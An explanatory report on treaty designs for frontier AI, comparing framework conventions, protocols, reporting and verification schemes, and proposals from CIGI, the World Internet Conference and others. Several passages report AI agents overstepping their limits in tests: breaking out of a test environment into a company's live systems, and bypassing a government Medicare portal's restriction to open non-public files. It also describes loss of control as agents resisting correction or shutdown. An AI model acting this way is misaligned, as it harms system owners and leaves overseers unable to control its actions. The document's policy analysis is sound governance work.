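# Treaties for frontier AI: framework conventions, protocols, reporting and review

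## Frontier AI and how treaties work

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased models that companies use internally. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering medical questions and planning a holiday. Legal scholars and policy researchers have proposed that states govern these models by treaty. One recurring design is a broad agreement, with details added by later agreements. Member states would report regularly, and a designated body would review their reports.

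The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave societies exposed. A treaty that starts general and becomes specific later is one possible answer, which is part of its appeal.

### Who builds frontier AI, and which risks cross borders

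Companies in the United States and China build most of the most capable models. The American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition in a 2025 California law to separate states that host a frontier developer from those that do not. The law counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere are estimated to fall below that line. A treaty could use a compute threshold like this one, which applies duties above a set amount of training computation, or a capability threshold, which depends on what a model can do in tests, for example at cyberattack.

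A host state is one whose law governs a frontier developer or its data centres. Most states are not hosts, so they have to deal with models built elsewhere by companies that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, they cannot license or tax. Three kinds of risk still affect these states.

Misuse means a person using a model to do harm. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacking group that used AI to speed up attacks on Ukrainian and European government targets, including military intelligence. Anthropic judged one Russian-speaking operator's methods to be consistent with Russian state espionage. The group ran phishing campaigns, hijacked hotel Wi-Fi and took over WhatsApp accounts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). If Anthropic's attribution is right, the model came from one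 country, the attacker from a second and the victims from several more, and no single government had authority over all of them.

Capabilities can cross borders in the same way. Internazionale reported that Anthropic also accused Alibaba of running more than 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude between May and July 2026. The complaint concerned distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the output of a more expensive one. Alibaba did not immediately comment. If the accusation is correct, rules that bind developers in one state may not keep the capabilities they build from spreading to others.

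Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and, at the extreme, resists correction or shutdown. Current examples are mild by that standard and involve agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out a task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two frontier developers each published accounts of agents that took unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI admitted the same month that its agents had broken out of a closed test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

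An accident is harm, or a near miss, that nobody intended. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. A government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, denied it some of the information. The agent bypassed the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The government said the agent had accessed no individual medical data. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox.

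The Medicare case could equally be classed as loss of control, since the agent worked around a barrier. The two categories overlap, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists both reliability failures and loss of control as malfunctions. For a treaty, the label matters less than how Australia found out. It learned of an intrusion into its own systems from a foreign company, which chose when and through which channel to report it.

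### How a treaty comes to bind

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that creates legal duties under international law. Treaties may be called conventions, charters, protocols or accords, among other names, and the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the choice of name normally has no overriding legal effect. An agreement can also have one of these names without being a treaty. President Trump and the leaders of six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but nothing in it legally requires them to change their behaviour, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out.

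The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is a treaty that sets out the common rules for treaties between states. States first negotiate a text, then adopt it. At an international conference, adoption requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption settles the wording but does not yet commit any state to follow it.

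States then sign the treaty. Most large treaties are signed subject to ratification, which means that a state that has signed has not yet consented to be bound. Signing entitles the state to ratify, and its only duty in the interim is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join.

A state consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it. The gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. A state may also enter a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters a provision for itself. It may not do so if the treaty forbids the reservation or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's purpose.

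Large treaties commonly enter into force, meaning that they become binding, only after a fixed number of states have ratified them. Some also require particular kinds of state to be among those that ratify. A frontier AI treaty could require ratification by both the United States and China, which would ensure that it covered most of the industry but would also let either country stop it from entering into force. If a treaty has no rule on entry into force, every negotiating state has to consent to be bound first. The process can take years. States adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980.

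From then on the treaty binds its parties, the states that have consented to it and for which it is in force. It creates no duties for any other state without that state's consent. Parties must perform the treaty in good faith, and under the Vienna Convention they cannot use their domestic law to justify failing to perform it.

All of these duties fall on states, because companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba cannot ratify treaties. If governments want a company to report accidents, the treaty has to oblige each party to make its companies report, which the party then does by statute, regulation or licence. The company answers to its national regulator, while the state remains accountable to the other parties. If a legislature never passes the necessary law, the government is in breach of the treaty even though the company may have broken no rule.

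Much of that national law would have to be new. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. None of the twenty except the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The sample leaves out the United States and China, which have the most developers that a treaty would need to cover.

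A party can withdraw from a treaty only as the treaty or the Vienna Convention allows, and it normally has to leave the whole treaty, not just some of its articles. The statutes that a state passed to comply with the treaty stay in force after it leaves, until its legislature repeals them.

### Framework conventions and protocols

States often use a single treaty to regulate one part of a problem in detail, without setting up a process for later agreements. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, contrast this with the framework convention, in which states first agree on goals, general duties and institutions, then set detailed rules in later treaties called protocols. Each protocol must be ratified separately and binds only the states that ratify it. Most protocols are open only to states that have already joined the convention. The ozone and climate treaties follow this pattern.

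Villalobos and Maas find at least three kinds of clause in a typical framework convention. The first kind sets objectives. The second contains broad commitments, such as a duty to take "measures" or develop policies, which are vague but still bind the parties once the convention is in force. The third creates institutions. The main one is usually a conference of the parties, which meets regularly to review how states apply the treaty and to negotiate protocols. A secretariat handles administration.

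A hybrid convention is a framework convention that already contains detailed duties on the points where states agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, regulated the transport of waste in detail and left liability for damage to a later protocol.

A national report is a party's periodic account of what it has done to meet its duties under the treaty. A treaty body is any committee, secretariat or conference that the treaty sets up to receive such reports and review compliance.

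In an invented example, four states, Arden, Borsa, Corvia and Dorn, negotiate a Convention on Frontier Models. Arden is home to a developer called Northlight, which trains its models in data centres in Borsa, so Arden and Borsa are both host states. The convention sets the goal of preventing serious harm from frontier AI and obliges each party to take "appropriate measures" and submit a national report every year. It creates a conference of the parties, a secretariat and a review committee of experts, and it enters into force after three ratifications. All four states sign, but only Arden, Corvia and Dorn ratify. The convention now binds those three, while Borsa owes them only the interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

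Two years later the conference adopts a protocol on serious incidents, defined as any case where a model enters a computer system without permission. Each party to the protocol must make its developers report such incidents to a national regulator within three days, and must then pass the reports to the secretariat and any other protocol party affected. Arden and Corvia ratify the protocol, but Dorn does not and remains bound only by the convention's general duties. Arden's parliament passes an Incident Act, which requires Northlight to report incidents from that day.

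Suppose that a Northlight agent then breaks into a hospital server in Corvia. Northlight informs Arden's regulator, and Arden informs Corvia. If the server had been in Dorn, Dorn would have had no right under the protocol to be told. Neither text allows anyone to inspect the data centres in Borsa, where Northlight trained the model.

The four states could have made the convention a hybrid by putting the three-day rule into it at the start. Corvia would have had the rule's protection two years sooner, but Dorn, which never accepted the rule, might have stayed out of the convention.

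### Reporting, review and verification

At the end of the year, Arden sends in a national report stating that the Incident Act is in force and that developers reported two incidents. Reporting means that a party states facts about itself.

The review committee reads the report, compares it with last year's and with Corvia's, and asks why Arden has written nothing about models that Northlight uses only internally. Review means that others examine a party's statement. A good committee can find gaps, contradictions and missed deadlines. But if the documents agree with one another, it will probably not find a third incident that Northlight hid from Arden, or that Arden hid from everyone else.

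Finding that incident requires verification, which means gathering evidence that does not depend on Arden's word. Inspectors might read Northlight's logs, or instruments might measure how much power a data centre draws.

The difference is easy to miss because a treaty with a long reporting form and a diligent committee can look strict even when all its information comes from the parties. With AI, the parties themselves rely on information from others. Arden can report in good faith and still be wrong, because it depends on what Northlight told it.

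In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported the breach by email, which is how Australia first learned of it. The Australian government then set up a task force to investigate, according to ITPro. Because the portal belonged to the government, investigators could in principle check OpenAI's report against Australian servers. A government doesn't have that access when the evidence is on a developer's machines abroad.

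A body that verifies that a party or a company has broken a rule may still have no power to enforce it. In the national systems that Schwab and colleagues mapped, almost every body that evaluates AI was set up without the power to act on its findings.

### What evidence exists

No treaty for frontier AI has ever taken effect. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards for frontier models and enable verification. Their statement is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) does not list the United States, China, Britain or France among the signatories. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but Villalobos and Maas observe that it gives less attention to the risks from more advanced models.

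Nobody can therefore point to a frontier AI treaty that has worked or failed. The evidence is indirect: legal arguments, draft treaties, the record of treaties on other subjects, the Council of Europe convention, existing reporting schemes for AI companies, measurements of the industry and the pace of AI progress, and what governments have so far agreed to and refused.

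## Proposals for a framework convention with later protocols

The idea of splitting a treaty into a general text and later detailed ones is older than the debate about AI. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, described it as a fairly recent technique that states had used mainly in environmental law. International law has no definition of a framework convention, and states follow no fixed model. The examples all split general terms from detailed protocols, which states can negotiate later or alongside the convention.

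Matz-Lück saw some benefits in framework conventions over "piecemeal" treaties, which each deal with one issue, but warned that a framework convention and its protocols are governed by the ordinary law of treaties, so they are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements. People often recommend the design for AI because it is flexible. If Matz-Lück is right, that flexibility has to come from something specific, such as vague wording, powers that states give to the conference of the parties, or a willingness to keep ratifying protocols.

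In a 2024 chapter, Villalobos and Maas conclude that a framework convention may be the most workable option for AI, but that it could be as ineffective as many earlier ones unless states make it a hybrid. The same chapter contains most of the objections to this design.

### Agreement across political divides

Villalobos and Maas think that if current trends continue, the world could end up with two AI treaties. The United States and allies such as Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea might agree on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead. Countries in the Global South that felt excluded might then conclude a rival treaty, perhaps with China coordinating, that required strict risk controls and a share of the benefits.

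A framework convention could bring both groups in because it would initially require little of them. It could contain a general duty to reduce the risks from advanced AI and a general commitment to share its benefits, and leave both to be defined in protocols. Villalobos and Maas also draw on the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, who argued that a standing conference limits each state's freedom to choose its negotiating partners issue by issue. A small state that joins early knows it will have a seat when the others discuss topics such as model evaluation.

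The precedent they cite is a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, concluded during the Cold War. The only binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, is less encouraging. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate it, but *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that no country of the Global Majority, a term close in meaning to the Global South, had signed it by July 2025. This is weak evidence against a convention open to all states from the start because, as Villalobos and Maas point out, outside states can join the Council of Europe's treaty only if all its parties consent, and many had little part in writing it.

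Matz-Lück, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, raises a deeper objection. If states need a framework convention because they cannot agree on details, they have probably reached a stalemate, and they will face the same stalemate when they negotiate the first protocol.

Whether that is right depends on why the states disagree. Some disagreements are about facts, such as how dangerous a kind of model is, and time and research can settle those. Others are about interests, such as whose companies have to slow down and who gets access to advanced chips. Waiting doesn't resolve these, and may make them worse as the leaders' advantage grows more valuable. The split that Villalobos and Maas predict is mostly about interests, so states have reason both to start with a vague text and to doubt that the detailed texts will follow.

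### Waiting for better knowledge

The argument from uncertainty rests on the Collingridge dilemma: governments can shape a technology while it is new, but by the time they know its effects, it is too entrenched to change easily. Villalobos and Maas see the two-stage treaty as a way to cope with this dilemma, because states can build the institutions now and write the detailed rules once people understand the risks better. A single detailed treaty, negotiated in a hurry, could fix poor rules in place for decades, since large treaties are very hard to amend. Binder's *Change and the Law of Treaties* describes the same tendency of treaties to "freeze" the law when they are adopted.

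A later protocol is also a treaty, so it postpones the point when the law becomes hard to change. The delay helps only if negotiators learn something in the meantime that still holds when the protocol enters into force, or if the protocol has a fast amendment procedure. Meanwhile, companies keep building and selling the technology, which makes it harder to control, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts.

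Villalobos and Maas accept much of this. They write that AI's risks may be more immediate than those of climate change, or the damage harder to repair, and they question whether the world can risk beginning with vague duties. In the past, protocols have entered into force from four months to more than twenty years after their conventions.

### Minimum duties and a single regime

General duties usually set a minimum but no maximum. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, for instance, mentions tax and price policies as measures its parties may take, and leaves them free to take others. An ambitious government can go much further than the text requires, but Villalobos and Maas warn that a reluctant one can treat the minimum as all it has to do. They cite work by Isak Stoddard and colleagues suggesting that the climate convention's lack of concrete duties may have contributed to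 slow cuts in emissions.

Legal reasoning is enough to describe both kinds of government, but not to predict which will be more common or which kind the host states will be. That would require comparing how states apply a general duty on frontier AI in practice. The Council of Europe convention does not provide that evidence. Schwab and colleagues found that eight of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had negotiated or signed it, but that none had thereby taken on any obligation aimed at general-purpose AI.

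Villalobos and Maas also argue for one regime rather than several. AI has many uses but depends on a concentrated chain of development, so separate treaties on deepfakes, safety and benefit sharing could place inconsistent demands on the same few companies. Putting these issues under one convention should reduce that risk.

The framework approach may also move the fragmentation inside the convention. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, has pointed out that states can ratify different protocols with different reservations. With nine protocols, as in one proposal described below, a party could be bound by any of 2^9, or 512, combinations. States would probably cluster into blocs, but one bloc could ratify the safety protocol and the other the benefit-sharing protocol, creating two rival regimes under a single name.

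Villalobos and Maas suggest that even a vague treaty may be better than none, because its conference of parties can gradually fill the gaps. They add that it could also be worse than none, by creating an illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowding out better solutions.

### Four changes to the standard design

Villalobos and Maas's main remedy is the hybrid convention, which would set detailed duties wherever states already agree. They find some agreement in UN General Assembly resolutions, which call for AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and respects human rights. They also see growing support for banning certain systems outright. Their candidates are highly advanced systems that could plan over long periods, that might be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), or that many people could easily misuse.

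This seems too optimistic. A government gives up almost nothing by voting for safe AI, so the vote is little evidence that it would accept a ban on long-range planning. American and Chinese companies are competing to build AI agents, which already plan and carry out tasks. Depending on how the drafters defined "long-range", the ban could cover these companies' main products. A hybrid can only be as detailed as what the parties agree on, and nobody has tested how much they agree on by asking states to accept a specific limit in a treaty text.

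A second remedy deals with drift. Most framework conventions are unclear about which protocols should follow, so Villalobos and Maas propose listing protocols that the parties must negotiate, possibly by set dates, and letting the parties add others later. The conference would then have an agenda from its first meeting. But the parties would still be free to reject the result. In the invented example from the previous section, Dorn could attend every session on the incident protocol, bargain in good faith and still refuse to ratify. A deadline can therefore get states to take up a problem they have neglected, but it does little if they oppose the solution.

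The third area is compliance, which framework conventions tend to mention vaguely or leave to protocols. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, included a duty to accept safeguards from the start. Villalobos and Maas want an AI convention to have an institution that can verify compliance immediately. If states refuse, the two would accept a basic system in the convention that the conference can develop without a protocol.

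The fallback may be the most useful of their ideas, because it needs the least agreement in advance. If the convention gives it the necessary power, the conference could require Arden's annual report to cover the models Northlight uses internally, and no state would have to ratify a protocol first. States that dislike scrutiny will anticipate this and may keep the conference's powers narrow.

Finally, Villalobos and Maas propose economic rewards. Parties could make access to their markets depend on compliance with international standards for risk management. They could also reserve some benefits of AI for states that comply with the treaty, much as the nuclear regime links access to peaceful technology with non-proliferation. Villalobos and Maas cite *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that incentives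 make treaties more effective.

The rewards would attract some states more than others. Access to Northlight's models might be a good reason for Corvia to join, since it has no AI developer, but Arden already hosts Northlight. To influence a host state, the other parties must offer or withhold something it lacks, most plausibly customers. A large enough group of importing states could make compliance a condition of sale, which would put pressure on developers even if their governments stayed outside the treaty.

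### The CIGI proposal

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) outline a specific treaty of this kind in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They list the treaty's components without drafting numbered articles, and they call their recommendations preliminary.

The convention's objective would be beneficial, safe and inclusive AI on behalf of all humanity. The three aims under that objective would be to realise and share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and make legitimate decisions about its future.

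The suggested principles include inclusive decision-making, priority for the most urgent problems, and readiness for worst-case scenarios. Another is that joint action must be sufficient to achieve the convention's objectives while infringing as little as possible on state sovereignty. States could cite the need for sufficient action to support inspections, or the protection of sovereignty to oppose them.

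The convention would create a conference of the parties. It would probably also include some means of reviewing implementation, promoting compliance and settling disputes, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe as typical of framework conventions. They suggest leaving any further institutions to the protocols to save time. Villalobos and Maas want more compliance mechanisms in the convention itself. Including them would slow adoption, but the convention would have some practical effect as soon as it entered into force.

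Cass-Beggs and colleagues sketch nine possible protocols, A to I, and note that other legal instruments might suit some of the topics better. Protocol A would widen access to safe AI tools and skills. They point out that 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 percent in Europe. Protocol B would direct AI towards goods that markets undersupply, such as vaccines and green technology. Protocol C would share the economic gains from AI between countries. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want governments to settle this early, because people are more willing to promise money they have not yet made. One model is the proposed Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit to donate profits above a very high level, for example 1 percent of global economic output.

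Protocol D covers global public safety. Protocols E to I are only topics so far. Protocol E would prevent a few actors from concentrating power through their control of AI. Protocol F would protect freedom of thought against extremely persuasive AI, and Protocol G would deal with military uses. Protocol H would set up a legitimate way to decide on AI developments that affect everyone. Protocol I would organise a worldwide discussion about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive tasks, and about AI that might be sentient.

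#### The safety protocol

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would negotiate Protocol D early. They argue that misuse or loss of control could kill millions or even billions of people, that such harm might be possible within a few years, and that every society has an interest in preventing it. They list three duties for discussion:

- No state may allow anyone under its effective control to develop or use an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community authorises it.
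- States must follow and enforce common standards for AI developers and for the companies that supply computing power.
- States must cooperate fully with verification, including the monitoring of AI facilities.

The phrase "effective control" would give Arden duties for Northlight and Borsa duties for the data centres, if both ratified.

What a developer may do would depend on a system's risk tier:

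| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No common restrictions, though governments may regulate |
| Two | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safeguards exist |

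A tier-two licence could require an outside safety evaluation and strong protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The joint laboratory in tier three is meant to end the race between companies and countries, because that race can lead them to cut corners on safety.

Five institutions would run the system. A political Council would set the risk thresholds and decide on enforcement, while a scientific Commission would estimate how risky each type of AI system is. An Agency would write the licensing standards, accredit the national bodies that issue licences and audit companies, and monitor states and companies. The Laboratory would be the only facility allowed to train AI systems above the limit for licensed development. An Adjudicator would hear disputes and recommend remedies to the Council.

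Suppose Northlight wants to train a new model. The Commission estimates the risk from this type of system, using tests of dangerous capabilities and rough indicators such as training compute. If the estimate falls in tier two, Northlight applies to Arden's accredited regulator for a licence. If it falls in tier three, Northlight has to stop, and the Council can decide whether the Laboratory should build such a system for shared benefit. The Agency monitors whether Arden enforces the decision.

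The tiers separate the political question of how much risk people will accept from the scientific question of how much risk a system poses. For the political question, Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest looking at other industries. Nuclear plants, for instance, typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year.

A limit on the risk from each AI system does little to limit total risk unless the number of systems is also limited. If each system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and 100 such systems ran independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1 percent. Over ten years it would be nearly 10 percent. Because the proposal defines risk as likelihood times severity, a catastrophe that affected the whole world would also call for a much lower limit on likelihood than damage to one reactor.

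The scientific question is harder, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that methods for assessing such risks are in their infancy. Where experts disagree, they propose producing a reasonable range of estimates and regulating according to the most cautious ones, which would also give developers a reason to improve the science. But if one reasonable expert puts the yearly risk at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 100, the second estimate decides the tier. The political fight that the tiers were supposed to confine to the Council would then move to the Commission, where it would be about whose estimates count as reasonable.

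Cass-Beggs and colleagues test the design on two imagined futures. In one, AI advances slowly and safety research goes well, so national regulation and a few common rules are enough. In the other, AI advances quickly and nobody knows how to control it reliably, so many advanced systems have to move to the joint laboratory, and the laboratory itself does not train the most powerful models it could. The institutions are the same in both futures, and only the number of systems in each tier changes.

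The second future also shows how much the protocol depends on who joins. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group start and eventually make the rules universal. Until then, the group would have to keep computing power from any outsider who might build a dangerous model. The protocol would not bind outsiders, so members would have to use their own measures, such as export controls. This would be very difficult if Borsa stayed out and kept its data centres.

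The authors write that many of the technologies for tracking the use of computing power worldwide are not ready, that tests for dangerous capabilities need more research, and that nobody knows whether developers can give adequate assurance of safety for such systems. They also leave open how to persuade states to accept limits on their own AI industries. This last gap is probably the largest, because tier three means that a host state hands its companies' most valuable future products to an international laboratory.

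### The World Internet Conference framework

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) instead starts with an institution. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and the proposal comes from an expert programme led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Most of the contributors are Chinese, and they include staff of Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

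The group wants the UN General Assembly to give a mandate to a global platform for AI safety and governance, built on existing UN offices. The platform would coordinate the work of other bodies, set standards and have some power to oversee implementation. It could then "gradually establish" duties for states through instruments such as international conventions. The group does not provide a draft convention or a list of protocols.

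One advantage of starting with an institution is that the General Assembly can create it by a vote, which national parliaments do not have to ratify. But such a vote cannot oblige a state to open its companies' records. Once the institution needed binding duties, states would have to negotiate them as they would any other treaty.

Broad participation is the strongest argument for using the UN. The World Internet Conference group cites a UN count of participation in seven major AI governance initiatives. Only 7 of the 193 UN member states had taken part in all seven, and 118 had taken part in none.

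Its mechanisms come from existing treaties and organisations:

| Problem | Proposed mechanism | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in frontier models | Monitoring and cross-border reporting | International Atomic Energy Agency; Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident |
| A crisis that one state cannot manage | Joint action to suspend research or stop a deployment | Emergency committees under the International Health Regulations |
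| States that ignore their commitments | Regular public review of compliance | World Trade Organization's reviews of trade policy |
| Unequal capacity between states | Duties that vary with development and technical ability | UN climate convention |
| Incompatible technical rules | Common standards and mutual recognition | International aviation and maritime organisations |
| Crimes that cross borders | Shared investigations and evidence | Budapest Convention on Cybercrime |

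The group also names the peer reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety as a model for the platform's work on risk.

Some of these borrowed provisions make sense at first sight. The nuclear notification convention requires a state to give immediate notice of an accident that may affect other states. A similar rule might have shortened the 84 days that Australia waited to hear about the breach of its Medicare portal, if the United States had been a party and had itself been told.

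The World Internet Conference group writes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions, but it spends only a few words on each comparison. It does not explain what an AI inspector would measure in place of nuclear material, or who could order a company to suspend its research. Villalobos and Maas complain that proposals for AI institutions rely on light analogies and risk copying bodies that do not fit. Before treating a mechanism's success in aviation or trade as evidence that it would work for AI, someone has to identify what made it work and show that AI has the same feature.

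The proposal offers a small test of the prediction that the world will split between a safety treaty and a benefit-sharing treaty. As the prediction would suggest, the World Internet Conference group asks for technology transfer, development funds and lighter duties for poorer countries. But it also asks for a common position on AI that escapes human control and for joint assessment of frontier models. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also include both benefit sharing and safety. Experts on both sides appear to agree on which topics to cover, although neither group speaks for a government.

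The proposals differ on chips and computing power. The World Internet Conference group treats export controls as a short-sighted obstacle to cooperation, while the safety protocol proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues might depend on denying computing power to outsiders. A framework convention could avoid this disagreement by referring only to "appropriate measures", but a protocol would have to specify who may buy the chips.

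### The proposals side by side

All three proposals describe institutions in more detail than reporting. None of them sets out what a national report must contain, when it is due or what happens if a state leaves something out. Careful drafting could fill these gaps, but it could not establish whether governments would report honestly, whether developers would tell their governments enough to make honest reports possible, or whether a review body would dare to criticise a host state. The only evidence on those questions so far comes from treaties on other subjects.

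| | Villalobos and Maas | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In the convention** | Broad aims and duties; detailed duties where states agree; basic compliance system; economic rewards | Objective, principles, conference of the parties, basic review and dispute procedures | No text proposed; a UN platform comes first, and conventions add state duties gradually |
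| **Left to protocols** | Disputed or uncertain issues, from a list with possible deadlines | Up to nine topics; safety rules, risk tiers and five institutions go in Protocol D | No protocols listed |
| **Who must report what** | No reporting duty specified | No national report specified; under Protocol D, states cooperate with monitoring and licence applicants may need outside safety evaluations | States report regularly on their responsibilities; companies and research institutions assess risks and share information |
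| **Who reviews it** | An existing or new institution, with a system the conference can develop | Under Protocol D, the Agency monitors states and firms, and the Council decides on enforcement | An international compliance review mechanism; auditors check companies |

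## Proposals that write the limits into the treaty itself

A framework convention leaves the hardest question to a later protocol, which must define exactly what a host state has to stop its companies from doing. Some researchers would rather set these limits in the first treaty. States would ratify the limits, the duty to declare and the system of checks together, and a state that disliked the limits would have to stay out of the treaty.

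A treaty of this kind needs a threshold, but there is little agreement on where to set it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposals for compute thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a ten-thousandfold difference. Most of the proposed thresholds are lower than those in existing law, including the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act.

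### Audits and a power to pause

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty without specifying a compute threshold. AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, would set the threshold, decide how to count the computation and revise the figure over time. A developer could continue work on a model above the threshold only as long as the institutes accepted that it posed no unacceptable risk. The treaty would ideally apply to military as well as civilian models.

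In the invented example, suppose Arden has ratified this treaty and Northlight starts training a model above the threshold. Arden's institute approves a schedule of evaluations during development. Its testers can at least examine part of the model's inner workings. At most, they get the weights and may retrain the model to see what it becomes capable of. They may also ask Northlight for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a set level. Accredited private auditors separately check how well Northlight protects the model from theft and whether its managers and staff take risks seriously. If the institute concludes that the risk is unacceptable, Arden must make Northlight pause.

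Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that train frontier models, would make the regular declarations. Each would have to identify its customers, much as banks do, and tell an authority designated by the state how much computation those customers use. Scholefield and colleagues do not specify how often companies would report. The reports could reveal that a developer had trained a large model without telling its regulator. States would check compliance through customs and financial records, remote monitoring of data centres and their electricity use, and inspections. An international institution might carry out the inspections, to reduce suspicion between states.

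The proposal is weakest in how it handles breaches. A company that ignores a pause is accountable to its own government, but the proposal sets no penalty for a government that ignores its institute. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising incentives, but their list of provisions makes neither conditional on compliance.

The pause also depends on immature tests. The UK institute has written that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti, who observes that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice make a weapon. The treaty's effect therefore depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If developers must prove safety,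 it is hard to see how an institute could approve any model today, and the treaty would amount to a ban above the threshold. If institutes must prove danger, they would seldom order a pause. The proposal leans towards the first reading, since it calls for the institutes to "be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, but it lets them decide what evidence is sufficient.

Each institute is also a national body and may get deep access only to models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. Corvia would be relying on Arden's institute to stop Arden's most valuable company. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

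### A halt on the way to superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risk of extinction from AI, propose a much stricter limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could kill everyone, and that developers are not on course to make it safe. Their agreement would stop progress towards it until that changes, possibly for decades. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same technical limits but different institutions.

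No inspector can establish whether a company is aiming at superintelligence, so both texts limit computation instead. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the parties assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Further training of existing models is also illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

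These limits would restrict developers immediately. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above the training limit in mid-2025. The owners of those models could keep running them.

Under a separate limit, any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. This limit fits the training limits because someone with undeclared chips would struggle to do a forbidden training run. At half its top speed and at low numerical precision, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 16 perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, a run would reach the monitored range, at 10^22 FLOP, in around a week, but would take about two years to reach the forbidden range,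 at 10^24 FLOP.

Each party would have to make four kinds of declaration:

| Declaration | When |
|---|---|
| A register of all chip groups above the limit, with their location, type, number, identifiers and connections | Within 120 days of entry into force, then at least every 90 days |
| Planned transfers of AI chips | At least 14 days ahead |
| Training runs that need approval, with the code, the expected computation and access to the data | Before the run starts |
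| Any run above the limits that the party discovers | No deadline, but the party must halt the run |

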